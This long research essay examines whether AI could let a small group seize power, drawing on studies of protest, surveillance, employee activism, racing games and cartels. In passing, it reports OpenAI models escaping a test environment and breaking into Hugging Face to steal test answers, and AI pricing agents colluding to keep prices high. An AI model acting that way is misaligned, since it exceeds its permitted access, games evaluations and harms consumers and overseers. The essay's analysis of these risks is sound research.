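Ordinary people could lose influence even if nobody broke the law. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) starts from the view that European elites accepted democracy in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes. Factory owners also needed healthy, educated workers, so they had a reason to support public schools and hospitals. If AI and robots did the work, the owners would lose nothing from a strike.

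AI could make protest rarer as well as less effective. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology helped them suppress further unrest. He also expects many people to retreat into entertaining virtual worlds.

In an extreme case that Carvalho presents as an unlikely catastrophe, rich families would stop selling goods and have robots make whatever they wanted. A family that owned a car factory could switch it to building household robots, which would grow its food and clean its house. The family would then need nobody's help, whereas even a feudal lord needed a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith. Since the family would no longer buy or sell much, the state would have little to tax.

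Countries rich in natural resources are a partial precedent for what Carvalho describes. Forethought notes that governments often become less accountable when they live on resource income instead of their citizens' taxes. Taxing a few AI companies could have the same effect. The precedent is only partial because oil states still need soldiers and officials.

Carvalho's argument is broader than the argument about coups because it would apply even if AI were cheap and many companies sold it. For the same reason, it gives less support to the claim that a small group would gain control. Thousands of wealthy owners might stop needing workers and still compete with each other. Some economists think elites extended the vote partly because they were competing among themselves, and that motive could survive automation. Carvalho shows how most people could lose their bargaining power, but it takes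 further argument to show that a handful of people would gain control.

He proposes competition policy aimed at limiting economic control, national AI systems outside the United States, and choosing some legislators by lot. Like Forethought's safeguards, these would need to be in place before people lose the leverage to demand them.

### What the models of late 2026 can do

The AI of late 2026 is much closer to replacing programmers than soldiers or political advisers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) work for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they found that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, provided that someone can check the answer. That task length has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

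Results are worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This fits Davidson's prediction that coding and mathematics would improve first because a computer can mark the answers, while political strategy offers no such quick feedback. He was more impressed by AI's persuasiveness, citing two studies that put it near the top of the human range. A plotter has to judge which general is bluffing and when to make the announcement, and METR's tasks are a poor guide to whether AI can do that.

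Even on checkable tasks, the figures depend on what one measures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human timings could make METR's task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, although the doubling time barely changed. That error equals only about four months of progress at METR's rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a much larger gap between estimates based on METR's trend and data on real work inside OpenAI. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times too long. Closing that gap would take about 18 months at METR's rate, but Naam found that the task length inside OpenAI was growing far more slowly.

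AI companies may be the first places where machines replace the people a leader depends on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on private data, and Anthropic removed most of the important parts of that data from the published version. According to the summary in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Even with that much help, the company still depends on its researchers, who can resign or object.

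Lifland and colleagues forecast that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Executives could then manage without almost any employee who resigned. To manage without human soldiers, they would also need robots that can fight and a government that had agreed to use them, and research software provides neither.

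## Whether cheap communication helps a small group or the people who could stop it

Until machines can replace employees and soldiers, anyone who wants to keep control of AI development needs other people to go along with it. Those people can also use phones and group chats to organize. The second premise holds only if cheap communication helps a small group more than it helps the staff, voters and protesters who could stop it.

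### What each side gains

Large groups have higher coordination costs to begin with, so they save more when communication gets cheaper. In the earlier example of four companies and 193 states, an agreement was already worthwhile for the companies, and only the states needed cheaper communication to make one worthwhile.

People who can easily talk to each other may still free-ride. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues told some university students how many others planned to attend an upcoming protest march in Hong Kong. Students who learned that the crowd would be bigger than they had expected became less likely to go. They behaved like Olson's free-riders, unlike the soldiers in Singh's account of coups, who join whichever side they expect to win.

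A small group gains a cheaper way to watch everyone else. Suppose a government worries about a million people and has a budget of one million. If it costs 100 to watch one person, the government can watch only 10,000 people, 1% of them, and has to guess which ones. If computers cut the cost to 1, it can watch everybody and pick out the organisers afterwards. Cameras also record people whether or not they agree, while an organiser has to persuade each person to turn up. A movement that wants strangers to join has to advertise, so the police can also find out where to go.

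### Protest in Russia

The best evidence that social networks help crowds comes from Russia, where fraud in the parliamentary election of 4 December 2011 set off nationwide protests. It is hard to tell whether social media causes protest, because cities with many users also tend to be richer and better educated. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) addresses this problem by using an accident in the history of VKontakte (VK), Russia's most popular social network.

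Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006 and personally approved its first users, who were mostly fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University. Their friends and relatives back home also joined early. As a result, cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years still had more VK users in 2011, but cities that sent more students a few years earlier or later did not. Enikolopov and colleagues used this difference to compare 625 cities, leaving out Moscow and Saint Petersburg.

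"Social Media and Protest Participation" (2020) originally reported that 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest on the weekend after the election by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023) reported that the paper had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities. With the right coordinates, each city's distance from Moscow was so closely tied to its distance from Saint Petersburg that the calculation could barely separate the two, and the test became too weak to show anything. Using driving distances instead, the corrigendum estimated increases of 4.3 percentage points and about 18%. Several other fixes gave similar results.

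The plausible range around the 4.3-point estimate is 1.6 to 11.6 points, and a simple comparison of cities that ignores the students gives only about half a point. So VK probably did encourage protest, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

VK seems to have increased protests by helping people coordinate rather than by turning them against the government. People in cities with more VK users were, if anything, more likely to vote for the government, and a few weeks before the election they were less likely to say they were ready to protest. In larger cities, protests were also less common where users were split between VK and Facebook. News of the fraud spread on both networks, but the split would have made it harder for users to plan a protest together.

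VK's effect was also stronger in bigger cities, where a crowd is harder to organise without a network. This fairly directly supports the idea that large groups gain most when coordination gets easier.

However, the protesters depended on Durov, who ran VK. Russia's security service asked him to block opposition groups on the network, some of which had more than 30,000 subscribers. He refused, arguing that users would leave for foreign competitors such as Facebook, but he lost control of the company in 2014. The Russian state did not seriously try to control online content until 2012, and it did so then largely in response to these protests. The study therefore measured the network's effect on the protests while the government was still unprepared.

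The result extends beyond Russia. In *Facebook Causes Protests* (2019), Fergusson and Molina studied many countries and also found that Facebook increased protest. To measure this effect, they used the fact that Facebook became available in different languages at different times. They point out that social media also helps governments detect and suppress protest.

### Facial recognition in China

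In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured how much AI helps a government facing unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, its police and other security agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more surveillance cameras. A year after buying facial recognition software, police departments were hiring fewer people and giving more of the new recruits desk jobs, so on a small scale AI was already reducing the number of people a government needs.

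Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing places that have it with places that don't is not enough to show whether it worked. Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead. Certain combinations of thunder, rain and visibility made local unrest more likely when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Where security agencies owned one standard deviation more facial recognition, the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller. Where they had more cameras as well as more software, it was roughly half as large. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks. This suggests that the police's ability to recognise the people on film mattered.

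The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the test it is barely statistically significant. The news reports may also omit unrest that officials censored, although Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less sensitive events. They don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Surveillance could also backfire by making people angry, but *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, a study of Communist Poland, provides little support for this. It originally found that places with more secret police had more protests but less sabotage. After a correction, the evidence on sabotage became stronger, while the effect on protests was no longer statistically significant.

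Together, the Russian and Chinese studies suggest that networks help crowds most before a government has learned to respond, and that AI helps governments catch up. But both studies concern governments with police and prisons. An AI company can read its employees' work messages and fire them, but it can't arrest them, and they can leave to work for a competitor.

### Whether a quick movement can last

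A movement that can gather a large crowd may still fail to get what it wants. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that organising used to be slow, and that this was useful. Leaders of the American civil rights movement spent months arranging cars, buses and loudspeakers, and learned to make decisions together as they did so. A movement that forms online can skip this work and draw an enormous crowd within days. But when the government offers talks or changes its approach, nobody has the authority to respond for the crowd. Officials may also take a big crowd less seriously if they know it took little effort to gather.

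The Russian movement fits this description. At its height in December 2011, protests took place in more than 100 cities, but later ones were smaller. After clashes with police in Moscow on 6 May 2012, prosecutors charged more than 30 activists, many of whom spent years in prison, and the movement faded without achieving anything tangible. Prosecutions on that scale could have broken a well-organised movement too, so the case doesn't prove Tufekci right.

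Data on many movements show the same pattern. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported that more than 40% of nonviolent revolutionary campaigns succeeded in the decades before 2010, but fewer than 34% had succeeded since. Chenoweth thinks the decline is due partly to reliance on online organising and partly to governments becoming better at resisting.

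In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues gave randomly chosen students in Hong Kong a payment that led them to attend one protest. These students were more likely to attend later protests, but only if enough of their classmates had also been paid. People seem to keep going when their friends go. Colleagues in an AI laboratory, who see each other every day, may therefore sustain cooperation better than strangers who meet through a hashtag.

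### OpenAI's staff against its board

Employees of an AI company have defeated its formal leaders once. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Four of the six directors had secretly agreed to dismiss him, and they told him on a video call.

Events then moved quickly:

- **Sunday 19 November.** Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Late that night Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman to run a new AI research group.
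- **Monday 20 November.** More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, over 90%, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, signed as well.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** OpenAI announced late in the evening that Altman would return under a new board, with only one of the previous directors.

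Online documents and messages let employees collect hundreds of signatures in about a day. Employees also posted the same sentence in support of Altman on the social network X, so each could see how many others agreed. But most of the 770 worked in one city and already knew each other, so with paper and telephones they might have needed only a week. The speed still mattered, because a week would have given the board time to win some of them over.

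Microsoft's job offer mattered more because it made threatening to resign less risky. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and it promised the employees similar work. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth far less if their colleagues had left. Each employee therefore had a personal reason to sign, which largely removed the temptation to let others sign instead.

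The law helped both sides. It gave the directors the right to dismiss Altman without asking investors or staff. But California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff could legally carry out their threat.

This is good evidence that a few leaders with formal authority can't ignore everyone below them, but weaker evidence that staff will keep power widely shared. The employees used their power to restore a chief executive, who rejoined the board in March 2024, and they could do it because one of the world's largest companies wanted the same result.

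### A statement by employees of rival companies

"Pacing the Frontier" was a harder test of coordination because its signers worked for competing companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they published the statement on 28 July 2026. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

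The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them didn't want a pause but wanted the option of slowing down later.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi put the number of signers at 1,224 and quoted a rough count by company. The percentages are approximate because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff (rounded) |
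|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Technology helped most with finding partners. On the statement's public website, a researcher at Meta could see that senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and would feel less exposed signing too. Collecting these names by letter from secretive companies would have taken far longer.

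The wording was still difficult to agree on. thezvi thought the organisers had gone about as far as possible without losing important signers, and admired them for it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, complained that they had played down the risk of human extinction. Phrases such as "emerging risks" were vague enough to cover both a model that breaks into another company's computers and one that wipes out humanity. A website makes it easy to sign a text, but people who disagree still have to find wording they can all accept.

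Shared fear was also a major reason people signed the statement. It came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. The models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Signers also objected to the competition between companies, none of which wanted to slow down alone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk.

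But the signers were not challenging their own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. In 2023 more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed a letter that threatened the company's survival, whereas about one in thirty signed the 2026 statement, which contained no threat. The comparison is not quite fair, because the organisers of the later statement seem to have concentrated on senior staff. The statement shows that employees of rival companies can agree on a request, but it doesn't show whether they could make an unwilling company slow down.

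The large group of employees who signed had found each other and communicated easily, but they turned to the government because they could not monitor or enforce a slowdown themselves. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. According to experts whom Nolan consulted, the companies wanted a neutral body to check that everyone was slowing down and to hold them all to the same rules. The heads of four companies called for a slowdown themselves about six weeks later, though that does not prove that their employees had persuaded them.

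### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Company leaders are in a much stronger position against a few employees than against hundreds. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

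The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

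OpenAI's account implies that it was enforcing ordinary confidentiality rules, while the researchers' account implies that it punished people for informing the outsiders who were meant to check its work. The public evidence is not enough to decide between the two accounts.

It is also unclear how much technology contributed. Email and chat make it easy for a researcher to contact an outside evaluator, but they usually leave a record that an employer can search. OpenAI's power to act came mainly from employment law and contracts. Most employers in California can dismiss staff without giving a reason, although the law protects people who report certain wrongdoing.

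Leaders don't have to monitor everyone if seeing what happened to a few people makes the rest careful. Similarly, a government can pick out organisers once it becomes easy to watch people. OpenAI's board could not have replaced the 700 people who threatened to leave in 2023, but three researchers in a company of about 10,000 could not make a comparable threat. They would have needed many colleagues to join them before they lost their jobs, and according to the researchers, the dismissals made colleagues less likely to join.

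### Tools meant to favour the defenders

Forethought wants to design coordination tools that favour defence, for example by helping a large group avoid exploitation by a small one. Apart from the confidential go-between described earlier, it has several other uses for AI in mind:

- **Facilitation.** An AI system interviews each member of a group in private, works out where they agree, and keeps revising a proposal until most of them can accept it.
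- **Negotiation.** Each party has an AI delegate that knows what it wants. The delegates talk through a neutral system that looks for a deal without revealing anyone's secrets.
- **Arbitration.** A neutral AI settles disputes quickly and can pay out money that the parties deposited in advance. Either side can pay for a human to review the decision.
- **Matchmaking.** AI assistants look for people who have something to gain from meeting, even if those people do not know it yet.
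- **Oversight.** Citizens check what public institutions are doing without seeing information that has to stay secret.

AI facilitation is an example of a tool that could help large groups more than small ones. Forethought imagines it for groups of 3 to 300 people. A group of 300 would need 44,850 conversations for every member to talk to every other, but only 300 if each member talked to an AI instead. A group of three would need three either way. The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" might have used such a tool to find which stronger sentences 1,200 people would accept.

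Forethought thinks facilitation is already fairly feasible. Negotiation and arbitration are harder when the stakes are high, because nobody can yet make the systems secure enough or show convincingly that they are neutral. Mathematicians have also proved that, even with perfect software, a mediator cannot always remove the parties' incentive to misstate what they want unless they give up some good deals. So tools that help people talk will probably arrive before tools that help them trust a binding deal.

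To introduce people who share a worry, a matchmaking system needs information about what worries them. If it reveals too much, a government or an employer can use it to find critics. For example, a system that could introduce three anxious researchers to 300 colleagues who share their concerns could also give all 303 names to management. But if the system keeps everything secret, criminals can use it to find partners.

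Forethought warns that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against the rest of society, and that a small group could use them to plan a coup. Confidential tools are especially dangerous because a conspirator's main fear is that a partner will talk. A system that let conspirators check on each other without exposing the plot would remove much of what now deters them. Forethought still expects some versions of these tools to do more good than harm, partly because they could help everyone else organise against such plots, but it is not yet confident which ones.

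## Why reaching an agreement is easier than keeping one

People who can communicate easily can also reach agreements easily. Whether they keep an agreement depends mostly on what each member would gain by breaking it. The third premise, however, is that lower coordination costs are enough to make them keep it.

### When talking is enough

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once they agree on a shop, neither gains by going to the other, so they need only a single message to coordinate. Game theorists call this a coordination game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies setting shared standards as a coordination game and capability races as a different kind of game. Two developers who want to compare safety tests need the same format, so neither has a reason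 to secretly use a different one.

Suppose instead that developers A and B must each choose whether to slow down or race, and that the outcomes are worth this much to them:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down doesn't change the payoffs. A would gladly make that promise, because B might believe it and slow down, and A could then get 5 by racing.

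The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied this comparison to the frontier developers in July 2026. Not everyone accepts the comparison. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a catastrophe more likely and provokes rivals into racing too, so it may not benefit even the racer. Suppose AI built in a hurry is so dangerous to its builder that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5. A now prefers to slow down if it expects B to do the same, and races only if it expects B to race. Some researchers call this a trust dilemma. Talking helps a great deal in this case, because each side needs only reassurance that the other will slow down.

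The danger of the technology therefore affects whether developers do better by all being safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who both developed AI unsafely earned 2 points each per round, and two safe players earned 1 each. But unsafe play also built up a risk, *p*, of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, and two who were always unsafe could expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each. Once the risk passed about 13%, both did better if both were safe, but each still earned more in any single round by being unsafe.

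In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. Two companies choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Suppose racing together raises profits by 20% a year, and moving together at the speed of safety research raises them by 10%. Both companies then do better at the slower speed if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. Each is still tempted to pull ahead, because a company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

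Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low enough, and pacing is the only one when it is high enough. In between, either can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Easy communication could decide the outcome in that middle range, but it would have much less effect if the companies disagreed about the danger. If company A believes that racing alone is worth 5 and company B believes it is worth 2, A will race whatever B does. B will expect this and race too, so one company unconvinced of the danger is enough to start a race.

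### How long a breach can stay hidden

Developers in a prisoner's dilemma may still keep an agreement if they face the same choice every month, because a developer that cheats this month can lose its partner's cooperation later. How well this works depends on the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery.

Let *T* be a developer's monthly payoff for racing while the other slows down, *R* the payoff when both slow down, and *P* the payoff when both race. In the table, *T*, *R* and *P* are 5, 3 and 1. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to next month compared with this month. If *d* is 0.95, a point received a year from now is worth about 0.54 of a point today. Suppose both developers slow down until one discovers that the other has cheated, and then both race forever.

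A developer that keeps the agreement gets *R* every month, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. One that defects gets *T* for the *L* months before the other side finds out, and *P* from then on:

*T*(1 − *d*^*L*)/(1 − *d*) + *d*^*L* × *P*/(1 − *d*).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T* − *d*^*L*(*T* − *P*), and rearranging this gives

*d*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If *d* is 0.95, *d*^*L* stays above 0.5 for lags of up to 13 months, so the agreement can survive a detection lag of that length. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 7/9 and the longest lag the agreement can survive drops to 4 months.

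This condition does not include the cost of talking, but technology can help by shortening *L*. Suppose the parties can afford one inspection a year, so a breach may go unnoticed for 12 months. That is quick enough when *T* is 5 but much too slow when *T* is 10. If inspections became twelve times cheaper, the same budget would pay for one a month, and the agreement could hold in both cases. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that verification between states lets the other side respond at once, so a defector cannot build a large lead and has less to gain by trying.

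A scheme can be easy to join and still lack any way to check that its members comply. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all developers should stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The developer could notify the others with a simple email. But they acknowledged that by default no one would monitor or enforce the pause, which would depend on goodwill. They suggested adding whistleblower programmes, or an outside auditor with the right to read documents and interview staff.

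Monitoring also has to detect a breach early enough for the other side to respond. An inspection in the fourth month won't deter a company that can win permanently in three. The calculation above assumes that a defector drops back to *P* once the other side finds out. If the defector has gained a lasting lead, it might keep getting 2 a month instead of 1, and the longest detection lag that still deters defection would shrink from 13 months to 7. If the lead is worth 3 a month or more, the defector does at least as well after discovery as it would have done by cooperating, so no detection lag is short enough to deter it.

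Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, showed how this could happen during a pause between two states even if inspections stayed equally effective. The states stop improving their AI but keep buying chips, so a state that cheats later can move faster. In Gan's example, a state six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it broke the agreement at the start, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. Monitoring is worth its cost only if the leader has at least about 6.9 months to respond, so the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start.

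These dates come from assumed payoffs and a hypothetical scenario, so they are not forecasts. The comparison between rivals is more useful. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Companies of similar strength, which are the most likely to agree on equal terms, may therefore have the least time to catch a cheat.

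Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar result for companies that keep new models private for a while before releasing them. The longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder pacing is to sustain.

### Knowing how close a rival is

More information does not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike one another's success. If there is a disaster,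 everyone gets 0.

Take two teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, so that *e* is 1, and let μ be 2. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these chances of disaster:

- **0%** if no team knows anyone's skill, including its own;
- **33%** if each team knows only its own skill;
- **42%** if every team knows everyone's skill.

A team that doesn't know how skilled it or its rivals are gains too little from cutting safety to make it worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take that risk. When every team's skill is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

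Having five teams instead of two also raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60% when no team knows its own skill or the others'. This supports the view that a small group of developers is safer than a large one, although more teams can reduce the danger in some cases where each knows only its own skill.

The finding about information depends on strong assumptions. The teams play once, the winner takes everything, and nobody can make an agreement or punish a rival for breaking one. Even within the model, more information can sometimes reduce the risk. If *e* and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each of two teams knows only its own skill and 67% when both know everything. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

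Their model is about knowing how capable a rival is, and the detection lag is about knowing whether a rival has broken a promise, but one inspection can reveal both. An inspector who checks a company's computing use may also learn that the company is only a month behind the leader. If the agreement is shaky, that news could frighten the leader into racing. An inspector who reported only whether the company had stayed under the limit would avoid some of this danger.

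### What talking does in experiments

Talking makes a large difference in a one-off prisoner's dilemma in practice, though it should make none to people who care only about their own payoff. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of experiments and found that pure self-interest usually predicted the results badly, especially the effect of language.

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than roughly 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Computer networks have mostly made it easier to send written messages, which raised cooperation less than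 talking face to face did.

Communication also made more difference in larger groups than in smaller ones, which casts some doubt on the second premise. Small groups do find it easier to cooperate without talking, even if larger ones may gain more from it. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) varied the number of players while keeping constant how patient they had to be for cooperation to be worthwhile. Cooperation still fell as the groups grew, because it became harder to guess what everyone else would do.

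*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports that meeting in person raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. It attributes about three-quarters of the increase to people judging whether the other person was cooperative and acting accordingly. Chief executives who meet may be able to judge each other too. But a board can replace a chief executive, and investors or a government may press even a trustworthy one to speed up development.

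Public statements look less promising. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports an experiment in which strangers could make public statements before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Some forms of communication did not help, and cooperation fell when people could publicly commit to an action. The September 2026 social media posts in which company leaders endorsed a slowdown were more like these statements than like a private conversation.

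People in laboratory experiments usually play for small sums. They have no shareholders to answer to, and none of them can take over an industry by defecting. The experiments therefore show that talking can build trust, but they show little about how much temptation that trust can withstand.

### Pricing software

The best evidence that technology helps small groups keep to an arrangement comes from sellers that use software to set their prices. Rival sellers face a prisoner's dilemma because they all earn more when prices are high, but each can take customers from the others by charging slightly less.

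*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested pairs of simple learning programs in a simulated market. Each program chose from 15 prices, saw what both had charged in the previous round, and learned by trial and error which prices were profitable. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not send messages, but they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made.

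The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, or set them to give future profits little weight, most of the extra profit disappeared, as the theory of repeated games predicts. Some collusion survived with three or four sellers, though it was weaker.

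Germany's petrol stations provided a test outside the laboratory after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals, because they had no list of users. Stations that adopted the software might have differed from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used each brand's overall adoption to predict whether a given station would adopt.

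Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, summarised the results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). Adopting the software raised margins by about 15%. In places with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted it. Assad and colleagues found no rise in such places when only some stations adopted it, and none at stations with no local competitor. If the software had only been better at predicting what drivers would pay, it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. Stations in markets where everyone had adopted it also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but not a rival's price rise. A station that expects its rival to follow within minutes gains almost nothing by cutting its price first. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any company had broken competition law.

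Language models can reach the same result with far less practice. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 set prices against each other. They told "patient" sellers to maximise long-term profit and short-sighted ones to focus on the present.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
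| One patient and one short-sighted seller | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

High prices fell most when the sellers differed from one another or when there were four or more of them. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Real companies differ in patience and information. For example, a developer that is running out of money cares more about this quarter than one funded by a profitable search engine does.

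*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Language models that saw both sellers' full price histories and named one price each round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Models that received only summaries of their own past profits, and revised their plans only occasionally, ended up close to the competitive price. How a company sets up its AI can therefore matter as much as which AI it buys. Here too, seeing a rival's moves seems to help keep prices high.

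### How long human cartels last

Cartels kept secret agreements long before they had software. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Half lasted at least 7 years, and just under a tenth broke up within two. An earlier review by the same economists, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), put the average across many studies at about five years, with one cluster of cartels collapsing almost at once and another lasting between five and ten years.

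These figures probably overstate how long cartels last, because a cartel that falls apart in a few months may never be prosecuted. Even so, they are evidence that cheating doesn't quickly destroy every secret agreement, and seven years is a long time in AI development.

Cheaper communication does not seem to have made cartels last longer. Levenstein and Suslow compared studies going back to the late nineteenth century and found little change in average duration, although the telephone, the fax machine and email all arrived over that period. Prosecutors also became much more active, which may have hidden some of the benefit. But if communication had been the main obstacle, one would expect a clearer increase in duration.

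The cartels that lasted worked hard to monitor their members. Many exchanged sales figures or sent them to a trade association or an independent auditor. About a third had a plan for compensating members when sales differed from the agreed shares, and these were less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Levenstein and Suslow concluded that ["Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels"](#), though cartels with more cheating would both punish more and collapse more often.

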